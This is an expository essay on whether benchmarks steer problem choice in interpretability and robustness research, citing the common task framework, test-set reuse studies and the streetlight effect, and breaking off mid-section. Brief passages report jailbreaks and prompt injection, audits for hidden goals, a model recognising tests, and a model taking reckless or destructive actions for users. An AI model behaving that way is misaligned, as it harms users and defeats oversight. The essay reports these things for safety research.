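# How available benchmarks shape the choice of problems in interpretability and robustness research

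## What it means for a benchmark to drive the choice of a problem

Interpretability research studies how AI models work inside, and robustness research studies how they fail on unusual or hostile inputs. In both fields, researchers often work on problems that come with a benchmark, which is a fixed task with data and a scoring rule for comparing methods. Critics say this habit pulls effort towards problems that already have a score and away from questions that matter more. Defenders answer that without shared tests, researchers cannot tell whether a new method beats an old one. People mean at least three different things when they say that a benchmark "drove" a piece of research, and it helps to separate these meanings before weighing the two sides.

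### The two fields and their funders

Modern AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers design this process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms. By Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard, someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. A diagram of a network that doesn't help anyone predict or change its behaviour would not meet this standard.

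*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a robust system as one that continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances. These include unfamiliar situations and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. For language models, the best-known case is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce text its developer tried to prevent. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production AI systems, though it adds that developers have greatly raised the effort an attack takes.

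People who worry about AI safety fund both fields for fairly specific reasons. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set aside roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research. It worried mainly that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. For robustness, it wanted exercises in which one team tries to make a system obey a safety specification very reliably and another team looks for exceptions. It considered such testing necessary to keep the probability of catastrophic failure low. For interpretability, it hoped people could use a network's internal representations to predict, monitor or modify what the network does.

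Studying models' internals has since become more urgent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could affect safety within 6 to 18 months. Developers monitor their models mostly by reading outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps.

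It is less clear whether interpretability can meet this need. The *Singapore Consensus* expresses doubt that interpretability techniques have yet shown much practical value beyond what simpler methods offer. Open Philanthropy had found few cases in which they beat methods that ignore a model's internals. It also offered to pay for interpretability benchmarks, so that people could compare techniques on standard challenges and the field could progress faster.

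### The basic terms

Suppose a school wants its pupils to write well. Good writing is slow to grade, so at the end of every term the teachers dictate the same hundred words and count how many each class spells correctly. The dictation is a benchmark, and the share of correct words is its metric. The dictionary spellings are the ground truth, the known right answers that the teachers mark against. A posted ranking of the classes is a leaderboard. Spelling is a proxy task because success at it is supposed to indicate progress towards good writing, which the school cannot measure directly. If the teachers then spend the whole term drilling those hundred words, the scores rise but the essays don't improve. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure.

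The words have much the same meaning in machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a predictive benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard, though in looser usage a benchmark need not have a leaderboard. The paper's example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where the problem is to identify each digit from 0 to 9. The score is the share of evaluation images that the model labels correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in ten thousand, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. The format descends from the common task framework, in which enrolled competitors work from shared training data and are scored neutrally on hidden test data.

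On its own, a benchmark score supports a fairly narrow conclusion. If the evaluation images are a fair sample and played no part in building the model, the score estimates how well the model will do on further images of the same kind. Computer-vision researchers treated ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a proxy for progress on image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this broader inference can be legitimate, but only with additional assumptions that someone has to state and defend.

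Ground truth is particularly hard to get in interpretability, because nobody can read off the correct account of how a large language model works the way anyone can label a handwritten 7. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They wanted to score, among other things, methods for finding circuits, where a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. If they had known the true circuit, they could have counted which parts a method found and which it missed. They did not know it for realistic networks, so they scored how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. They also trained one network around a known circuit to check methods against a right answer. Builders of interpretability benchmarks generally face this choice between an artificial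 network with a known answer and a real network with an indirect score.

### Reporting, reshaping and choosing

In its weakest sense, "benchmark-driven" means only that researchers used a benchmark to report a result. For example, Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside company's benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic sells agents that read web pages and emails, so it has reason to care about prompt injection with or without the benchmark. This kind of reporting is close to universal. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a field in which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. The use of a benchmark in a paper is therefore almost no evidence about why the researchers chose the topic.

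A stronger claim is that the benchmark reshaped the question, so that researchers start from a problem they would have worked on anyway and end up with the version they can score. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made this charge against a large body of work on defending image classifiers. The security question was whether an attacker could make a deployed system err, but most of the papers addressed whether a slight change to a correctly classified image, within a fixed limit, could flip its label. Gilmer and colleagues called these problems "abstract, toy games" that matched no specific security concern. They blamed scoring only in part, because they also traced the focus on small changes to an early and surprising finding that changes invisible to a human could fool a state-of-the-art classifier, which suggests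 that a striking result can narrow a question before a leaderboard for it exists.

The strongest claim about a benchmark's influence is that it drove the choice of problem, meaning that the researcher would have picked a different project if nobody had built the benchmark. For a whole field, the size of this effect is the share of projects for which that is true. Nobody can observe which projects researchers would have picked without the benchmark, so the evidence has to be indirect. It might come from how topics shift after a benchmark appears, from comparisons with similar topics that never got one, or from what researchers say about their own decisions.

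The definition doesn't specify what else would be different in a world without the benchmark. If another group would have released a near copy six months later, removing only this benchmark changes little, even though removing every benchmark of its kind might change a great deal. Criticism of one leaderboard therefore rests on a different counterfactual claim from criticism of leaderboards in general, and evidence for the first claim need not support the second.

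Simple counts of papers can also mislead because existing research can influence which tasks a benchmark includes. Mueller and colleagues included two of their four tasks, arithmetic and a sentence-completion task about names, because interpretability researchers had already studied them extensively, so the benchmark cannot account for all the papers on those tasks. A task may also be popular because it is easy to study. Sharkey and colleagues use the label "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of picking tasks that are simple to define and to study mechanistically. Such tasks attract researchers and are the easiest to turn into benchmarks, so research and benchmarks would concentrate on the same tasks even if benchmarks had no influence on anyone.

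Critics often fail to separate the three claims. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be the main unit of value in machine learning, says within a few sentences that the field focuses too much on small gains over the best previous score, that which method wins often depends on the test set, and that benchmarking favours some tasks and marginalises other goals. Only the last concerns the choice of problem. Evidence that random variation between training runs can exceed a reported gain is a good reason to distrust rankings, but it doesn't show what researchers would have done without them.

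Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a benchmark's scores once people compete on it, which is separate from whether the benchmark led them to choose the problem. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), on models that simulate matter atom by atom, explains that once funding, publication or career visibility depends on a benchmark, people build models that score well on it but sometimes do worse on unfamiliar problems that matter more in practice. This can happen on a problem everyone would have studied anyway, and a benchmark can draw people to a new problem without anyone gaming the score. A project is also no worse merely because a benchmark prompted it, and if the benchmark concerns a neglected and important question, changing what people work on is the best thing it could do.

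Some people who build benchmarks hope to influence which problems researchers choose. Mueller and colleagues write that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and they intend their leaderboards to encourage progress as well as record it. They claim that a key goal of much mechanistic work is to locate mechanisms and concepts precisely inside a network and confirm them by intervening on it. Other researchers can dispute that, as they could any statement of priorities.

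Funders make such statements too, sometimes to steer researchers away from benchmarks. In 2026 the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences asked for tools to detect and reduce deception by language models, "moving beyond typical academic benchmarks". It ruled out research on the training objectives of sparse autoencoders unless the applicants also tested the effect on monitoring or steering a model. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a few active features from a large dictionary. People hope to be able to interpret these features.) The funder probably expected such proposals, since it excluded them, but we can't tell from this whether benchmarks or something else would have prompted them.

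### What would count as safety-relevant understanding

The claim that benchmarks pull work away from what matters requires a definition of what matters. Here, that is safety-relevant understanding, meaning knowledge of a model that would change a justified decision about whether or how people can use it safely. This is narrower than Sharkey and colleagues' definition, which allows any practical goal. An accurate account of how a small model completes a sentence with the right name may well count as understanding under their definition. On its own, it would not change anyone's decision to deploy a model, although the method behind it might later help produce knowledge that would.

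A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to judge whether it hides a goal, meaning that it behaves well when observed but is internally disposed towards some other end. Anthropic has already made this kind of judgement. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". It relied partly on alignment audits, which investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviour.

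An interpretability tool contributed to the audit before that model's release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal values in words and a second copy to reconstruct those values from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, so a developer may need other evidence before releasing the model.

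The definition also covers how people use a model after release. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model represents these actions as transgressive while it takes them. If so, clearer prohibitions will probably not be enough, which strengthens the case for monitoring.

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on a tool's true accuracy. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the model hides a dangerous goal and will release it only if the chance falls below 1%. An auditing tool catches 80% of hidden goals and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to

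(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.4%,

and release is justified. If the tool catches only 20% of hidden goals, a clean result leaves the chance at about 1.7%. The developer should hold the model back, as before the audit, and an alarm would only confirm that decision. In this case the weaker tool provides some information and no safety-relevant understanding.

Researchers usually measure how often a tool catches a hidden behaviour by testing it on models in which they planted the behaviour themselves, since only then do they know the right answer. *AuditBench* (2026), for instance, supplies 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools by how much they help an investigating agent, warns that results can vary considerably with the training method used to plant the behaviour, and that it is unclear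 whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. For example, a tool with a catch rate of 80% on the benchmark might have a rate of only 20% on the model a developer needs to check.

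## The common task framework and the case for it

Speech recognition and machine translation adopted shared benchmarks in the 1980s, after both fields had lost the trust of their funders. This practice is called the common task framework. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has told this history in several lectures, and defenders of benchmarks still rely on it.

### How two discredited fields regained their funding

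In the 1960s the US government funded research on machine translation and speech recognition, and John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, thought much of the work was worthless. He chaired the committee behind the 1966 ALPAC report, which advised the government to fund work on translation only if it had realistic and fairly short-range goals. Three years later, in an article about speech recognition, he compared most people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything definite. Liberman blames these two documents for the lack of US funding in both areas from 1975 to 1986.

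Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended the lack of funding by proposing that every funded group take the same well-defined test on shared data, which a neutral government body (now called NIST) would score. Narayanan (2024), in *Pre-read*, a note for a course on the limits of prediction, summarises Liberman's account, in which this approach was a response to a credibility crisis. Liberman thinks no other kind of programme could have won US funding at the time, because a sponsor who had been disappointed before wanted protection from impressive demonstrations that led to no further progress.

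Many researchers disliked the tests at first, and some felt they were back in first grade. But people who had objected to two evaluations a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour, and some groups joined without funding because taking part had become valuable in itself. Wayne could also show his sponsors a chart of progress over time, which helped sustain funding for about three decades.

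Wayne's sponsors already wanted machines to transcribe and translate speech, and they used the benchmark to measure progress toward that goal. A field that adopts the framework without such sponsors has to get its goals elsewhere, and may take them from the benchmark.

### What each part prevents

Each part of the framework guards against a particular way of getting a misleading result.

Testing methods on the same data makes their results easier to compare. If one group tests its speech recogniser on studio recordings and another uses noisy phone calls, it is hard to tell from their error rates which recogniser is better. Sharing data doesn't remove every bias, though. Wikle, Cressie and colleagues adapted the framework to maps and satellite measurements in *A Common Task Framework (CTF) for objective comparison of spatial prediction methodologies*. They point out that the people who supply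 the data may also be developing a method, and may pick data that suit it. They suggest covering a wide range of conditions, or letting an algorithm choose the conditions at random.

Having competitors enter their own methods protects against weak baselines, because a researcher who reimplements a rival's method has much less incentive than the rival to make it work well. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) identifies weak baselines and selective reporting as current problems in machine learning for physics, engineering and biology. Enrolment probably also reduces selective reporting, because a group that has signed up publicly finds it harder to withhold a bad result.

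The hidden test set prevents a program from scoring well by memorisation. A program that stored every training example with its label would get a perfect score on those examples and be useless on anything new. Hiding the test set also stops researchers from trying many variants of a method and reporting whichever one happened to suit the test items.

Under neutral scoring, an independent referee fixes the metric in advance and applies it to everyone, so researchers can't choose the measure after they have seen the results. This answers Pierce's complaint about obscure failures, because the score now shows when a system has failed.

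None of these parts guards against a badly chosen task. The organisers pick the task and the metric before the competition starts, and the results show only who did best on that task by that metric.

### Donoho's argument and Recht's reply

Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, makes the strongest general case for the framework in *Data Science at the Singularity*. He attributes machine learning's recent rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", meaning that a researcher can rerun another group's experiment within minutes and then start changing it. He thinks this requires shared data, shared code and public benchmark competitions, which he calls challenges.

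Donoho supports this by considering cases where one ingredient is missing. In the Netflix competition, which ended in 2009 with a prize of $1 million, teams had the data and the metric but didn't generally share code. Outsiders could see who had won, but they couldn't build on the winning method or check whether it was a set of arbitrary tweaks that happened to score well. In much clinical research the patient records are private, so other groups can't repeat the work. Researchers who share data and code but have no challenge can explore, but they have no single number to focus on together.

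With all three in place, someone downloads the best existing method, changes it, and submits the result. If the score rises, everyone sees it on the leaderboard and can start from the improved version. Donoho considers this loop more important than any particular technique. The neural network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom by winning the 2012 ImageNet contest, but he believes that if a different kind of method had won, investment would have gone to that method instead, and the methods built on it would have improved in much the same way.

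This claim is hard to test. Donoho's examples are mostly successes. He also estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times more computing power than when the smartphone era began, and that growth would have sped up research under almost any arrangement. His protein-folding example is mixed. CASP, a recurring contest, has run since 1994, and by his account it produced gradual improvement for decades before new machine-learning ideas and DeepMind's computing resources produced a jump.

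However, second-hand evidence from robustness research suggests that shared data and a clear metric don't guarantee fast progress. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (Gelman, 2024) reprints a comment by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman about a graph she had seen at a talk. The graph tracked certified robustness, a score based on proofs that no change within a set limit can flip a model's answer, on standard datasets including ImageNet and MNIST. It showed little improvement over seven or eight years, even though each point came from a paper that had set a new record.

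Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Donoho in "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility". He agreed that the practice is effective and analysed its mechanism and drawbacks. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, likens the process to distributed optimisation, in which many people search for a better score at once. They use a form of hill climbing, in which they try a small change, keep it if the score goes up, and continue from there. Recht (2026) writes in *Benchmarking Culture* that once people declare their expectations and metrics, "everything becomes optimization".

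The drawback is that a community working this way fixes on goals where hill climbing is possible, meaning that researchers can score an attempt quickly and small improvements to a method produce small improvements in the score. Speech recognition meets both conditions, but finding out whether a model hides a dangerous goal may meet neither, since an investigator who is halfway to the answer might have no partial result to score.

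Recht also observes that the culture has no place for papers showing that something can't be predicted, because somebody can always change the rules slightly and succeed. That seems a serious drawback for safety research, where a developer may most need to know that a method does not work. Donoho concedes that the DARPA style of challenge was narrow. Data analysts of an earlier generation would have accepted "understanding" a dataset as a legitimate result, and interpretability researchers often want a similar understanding of a network.

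### What happened when everyone reused the test sets

Machine learning adopted most of the framework but dropped one of its main protections, the hidden test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including narrow research goals, gaming and overfitting (tailoring models to the quirks of a particular test set). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these criticisms and asks why benchmarks worked anyway. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test set locked away, but they put it online, where model builders used it repeatedly.

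The theory gives good reason for concern. Suppose a test set has *n* items, and someone submits *k* sets of random guesses, keeps the ones that happen to score above chance, and combines them by majority vote. The combination knows nothing about the subject, but it will look as though it does. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) states that a simple strategy of this kind can inflate the score by as much as

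√(*k*/*n*).

With 10,000 test items and 100 submissions, this comes to √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, also has 10,000 test images. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on it, which is so much reuse that the formula no longer rules out any score.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage reuse had done. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they drew on photographs that people had uploaded to the same website in a similar period, and they hired online workers to check the labels, as the original team had. They then ran a decade's worth of models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images. A few of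 the results show the pattern:

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
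| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Yet the models' ranking by accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop = adaptation to the old test set + difference between the two sets + chance.

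Chance can move a score on 10,000 images by about one percentage point either way, which is far too little. To separate the other two causes, they compared older models with newer ones. The newer models came out of more years of tuning on the same test images, so if adaptation had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. They generally lost less. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. (Part of the CIFAR-10 figure may be simple arithmetic, since a model at 98% has almost no room left to improve on the old images and more room on harder ones.)

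The remaining explanation was a difference between the test sets. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Small choices about which photographs to keep could therefore change a score by ten points or more. This eases the concern about reusing test sets, but it should make people wary of treating a score of 83% as a general measure of how well a model recognizes images.

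*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, which Hardt and Recht both worked on, helps explain why reusing test sets did so little harm. The theoretical worst case needs models whose errors vary independently, so that someone can combine lucky guesses from each. Real models tend to get the same images right and wrong. Only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can affect which ranks higher, and when there are few of them, a model can gain less by luck.

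For example, two hypothetical models might each be about 80% accurate on the same 10,000 images. If their errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on about 32% of images, and the gap between their scores would have a standard error of √(0.32/10,000), or about 0.57 percentage points. If their errors overlapped enough that this happened on only 8% of images, the standard error would fall to about 0.28 points, and researchers could detect a gap half as large with the same test set.

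Similarity between models may also explain why their rankings hold up when their scores don't. If models tend to misclassify the same images, a harder test set lowers all their scores but preserves their order. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. His best evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

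This stability has limits. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that the choice of tasks strongly affects which methods rank highest. Hardt finds that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, as is common for language models, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. A stable ranking of image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a ranking of interpretability methods would be stable, particularly if that ranking averages over several tasks.

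### The case for safety benchmarks

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied the argument to safety in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays from 2022. They concluded from the machine-learning community's behaviour that metrics largely direct its effort. Most researchers won't reorganise their careers around an abstract argument about catastrophe, but many will work on a well-defined problem if they can measure their progress. A good benchmark lets them contribute to safety without first settling any philosophical disputes. Hendrycks and Woodside add the condition that the work should improve safety without also making models more capable in general.

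In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, announced SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks of this kind in areas including robustness, monitoring and alignment. Schmidt Sciences, which funded the prizes, asked applicants two years later to move beyond typical academic benchmarks. One winner, AgentDojo, tests AI agents against prompt injection. Another, Poser, tests whether people can examine models' internals to identify the ones that misbehave only when they are unlikely to get caught. Interpretability researchers held their own competition, a shared task, in 2025.

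Hendrycks and Woodside agree with the critics' main premise that benchmarks influence what people study. Otherwise, a safety benchmark would attract nobody, and there would be little point in offering prizes for one. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can write a benchmark for the problems that matter. SafeBench shows that funders and researchers think this is possible for some problems, but awarding a prize to a benchmark doesn't show that it has made any system safer.

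### What the defence relies on

The successes that defenders of the common task framework cite had three things in common: the tasks had right answers, the models weren't trained on the test data, and better scores meant progress toward the goal. Some researchers argue that much of alignment and interpretability lacks all three.

Right answers were easy to get in speech recognition, because a person can listen to a recording and write down the words, but they are harder to get in other fields. Wikle and colleagues note that even satellite measurements contain errors, which makes the held-back data imperfect, so they prefer simulated data for which they know the truth. Donoho describes a drug-trial challenge that also used simulated data. Its organisers invented patient populations, hid the rules that had generated them, and offered $30,000 to whoever best recovered the subgroups. But someone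 then has to show that the simulation resembles reality.

The supply of right answers can also run out, which Hardt expects to happen as models overtake the people who grade them. Models can judge one another instead, but they are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias with a small number of human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

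Keeping the test data hidden mattered less than the theory implied, at least for image classifiers. People tuned their models against public test sets for years, and the rankings remained reliable. But they generally trained those models on a separate, known set of images. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it included the test questions. A weaker model may then rank higher because it was trained on more of the test material. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, so that all are equally prepared. *Position: AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard*, a 2025 paper, recommends replacing fixed benchmarks with competitions that keep producing new tasks. Wyder and colleagues plan a similar contest for scientific models, in which entrants predict sea surface temperatures they have never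 seen.

A benchmark alone can't show whether a better score carries over to the real goal. Researchers have to measure both the score and the goal, or at least something closer to the goal, on the same systems. They could do this for ImageNet because other labelled image collections existed, and models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on those as well.

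## How a benchmark shifts the choice of project, and how large the effect is

If benchmark scores also affect which projects researchers start, it matters more whether a better score carries over to the real goal. A benchmark can influence that choice without making anyone care more about the problem, because it makes work on the problem easier to start and to publish. Researchers in language processing describe parts of this process from their own experience, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The best causal evidence comes from a laboratory game and from genetics, and none of the studies discussed below measures the effect in interpretability or robustness.

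### What a benchmark changes for a researcher

A benchmark spares researchers most of the work of setting up an evaluation. Without one, a doctoral student testing a new method for finding the parts of a network that cause some behaviour has to define success, collect examples, write scoring code and get earlier methods running for comparison. This can take months, and the student may discover at the end that the task was badly designed. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, count sharing this work as an advantage, since rich institutions can pay to collect and label data that everyone then uses.

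A benchmark also comes with earlier results, which give the student a score to beat. These results help less if the student's approach is unlike the existing ones. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that someone with a very different approach has to develop it and make it competitive at the same time. The established methods have had years of tuning, and their users share training recipes and software that a newcomer would have to rebuild.

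Next, the student has to convince reviewers. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The interviewees regarded benchmark improvements as the only results reviewers accept without further justification. One said that the immediate goal of a typical paper has to be "another 2%" and a bold entry in the results table. Reviewers can compare two scores even if they don't know the topic well.

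If the paper succeeds, the next project on the same benchmark gets easier, because other groups publish their code, somebody turns it into a library, and new students learn to use it. Gururaja and colleagues call one result a "software lottery", in which researchers' choice of methods depends partly on what the common software makes easy. Reliance on shared software seems fairly recent in NLP, since several of their interviewees remembered writing code from scratch or using their research group's programs.

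These savings don't reach everyone equally. Once reviewers expect large experiments, a small group may need more resources to publish an idea than it would with no benchmark, as Diaz-Rodriguez argues in *Position*, which proposes making ideas the main unit of value. In that case, the benchmark makes unusual projects harder to carry out, even though it saves work on incremental ones.

The process eventually slows down. The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that a new method sets off a wave of papers applying it to one benchmark after another, until the easy gains run out and such papers become harder to publish. Researchers then turn to the method's flaws, and the interviewees gave interpretability as one example of this later work. So researchers might move to interpretability when a benchmark stops producing easy gains, even if no interpretability benchmark exists.

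Lotfi and colleagues group the effects of benchmarks into three kinds. Benchmarks affect who can take part, because competing for records takes computing power and engineering skill. They affect what those people work on, because small measurable gains are rewarding and departing from the usual approach takes a lot of resources. They also affect which ideas survive, because an idea may be useful in ways that nobody has thought of yet and that current tests can't measure.

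Their historical examples only partly support these claims. Researchers described neural approaches to machine translation in 1997, but an older statistical approach led the benchmarks for many years. Lotfi and colleagues think benchmark pressure can delay such a change, though they also say that neural translation needed more data and computing power to compete, and that benchmarks eventually confirmed its success. Another example is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a way of training models to produce realistic images. It did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted it was strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

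### When following the benchmark is a mistake

A researcher may be right to switch to a problem because it has a benchmark. The following invented numbers illustrate what the decision depends on.

Problem A has a benchmark. A result on it would have a safety value of 2, in some common unit, and the researcher has a 0.6 chance of getting one. Problem B has no benchmark. A result would be worth 10, but the chance is only 0.1. If both projects take equally long, their expected values are

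A: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

B: 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

and the researcher should choose A. If a result on B were worth 20, its expected value would be 2.0, and B would be the better choice. In general, B is better when

value of B / value of A > chance on A / chance on B.

The right-hand side here is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so following the benchmark is a mistake only if a result on B is worth more than six times as much as a result on A. If B also takes twice as long, a result on B has to be worth more than twelve times as much.

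Suppose A's chance of success would be only 0.3 without the benchmark. Its expected value would then be 0.6, and the researcher should work on B, which is worth 1.0. With the benchmark, A is worth 1.2 and B is still worth 1.0, so the benchmark has driven the choice of problem in the strong sense and has also improved it.

Researchers can choose the wrong project when their rewards differ from the value of the work. Someone whose career depends only on getting results will pick A, which has a 0.6 chance of success against 0.1 for B, even if B is worth 20. Most people probably care about both their career and the value of the work. Suppose any result brings a career benefit *r*, measured in the same unit as safety value. With B worth 20, the researcher compares 0.6 × (2 + *r*) with 0.1 × (20 + *r*) and prefers A when *r* is above 1.6. A career benefit smaller than the safety value of the result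 on A can therefore be enough to produce the wrong choice.

The researcher can also overestimate A's chance of success. The 0.6 should be the chance of a result that helps with safety, but the chance of a higher score is easier to estimate. If only half of the higher scores bring any safety benefit, A is worth 0.6, and B is better even at its original value of 10. A is also worth less if fifty groups already work on it and the next result adds little to what they have found.

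Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) use a similar economic model to ask when deep learning makes a scientific idea worth pursuing. In their model, a tool can justify a project by raising its expected value or by reducing the resources it requires. A benchmark can do either, and researchers who disagree about a benchmark may simply estimate these quantities differently.

Both calculations above leave out what other people learn from an attempt. A failed project on B may save the next group a year, but the researcher who failed gets little credit for it. This benefit to others is central to the most careful study of how available information affects the choice of projects.

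### Evidence from a game and from genetics

The streetlight effect is named after a story about someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model, an experiment and data on genetic research to study whether accurate information about one decent project could leave a whole group worse off.

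Their model shows how this can happen. Five people each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. A project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1, and 15 with probability 0.2. Everyone sees the first-round results before choosing again, and several people can pick the same project and each get its full value. If they know nothing at the start, they try different projects in the first round and then all choose the best one they found. On average, each person gets 3.6 in the first round and about 11.0 in the second, for a total of 14.6.

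Now suppose they know from the start that one project is worth 6. Anyone who picks it twice gets 12, while someone who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, for a total of 11.4. It is therefore sensible for each person to pick the known project, but when everyone does, the group loses the information that exploring would have produced and nobody finds the projects worth 15.

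In the experiment, groups of five played a similar game, in which they looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20% chance of a more valuable ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond, the most valuable. In some rounds, the players learned at the start what one mountain contained. The main version had 120 players and 480 rounds:

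| What players knew at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Diamond found, if there was one | Payoff, as share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| Location of a topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Location of a ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Location of a diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Only the ruby did harm, reducing payoffs by about 5% and the chance of finding a diamond by 56%, as Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate after adjusting for differences between sessions and rounds. The loss in payoffs was small because a ruby is still a fairly good gem. Benchmarks may hide a similar loss, since researchers who all work on a decent problem will produce plenty of decent results, and nobody will see the breakthroughs they missed.

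Competition reduced the effect. When only the first three people to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, knowing about a ruby no longer lowered payoffs, although it still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points. When only the first person could earn anything, the effect disappeared.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genes that cause diseases. They used a database that scores the evidence for each gene-disease link. They called a link weak if its score was below the 60th percentile, medium if it was between the 60th and the 90th, and a breakthrough if it was higher. For each disease, they took the best link found before 2000 and followed the research until 2019.

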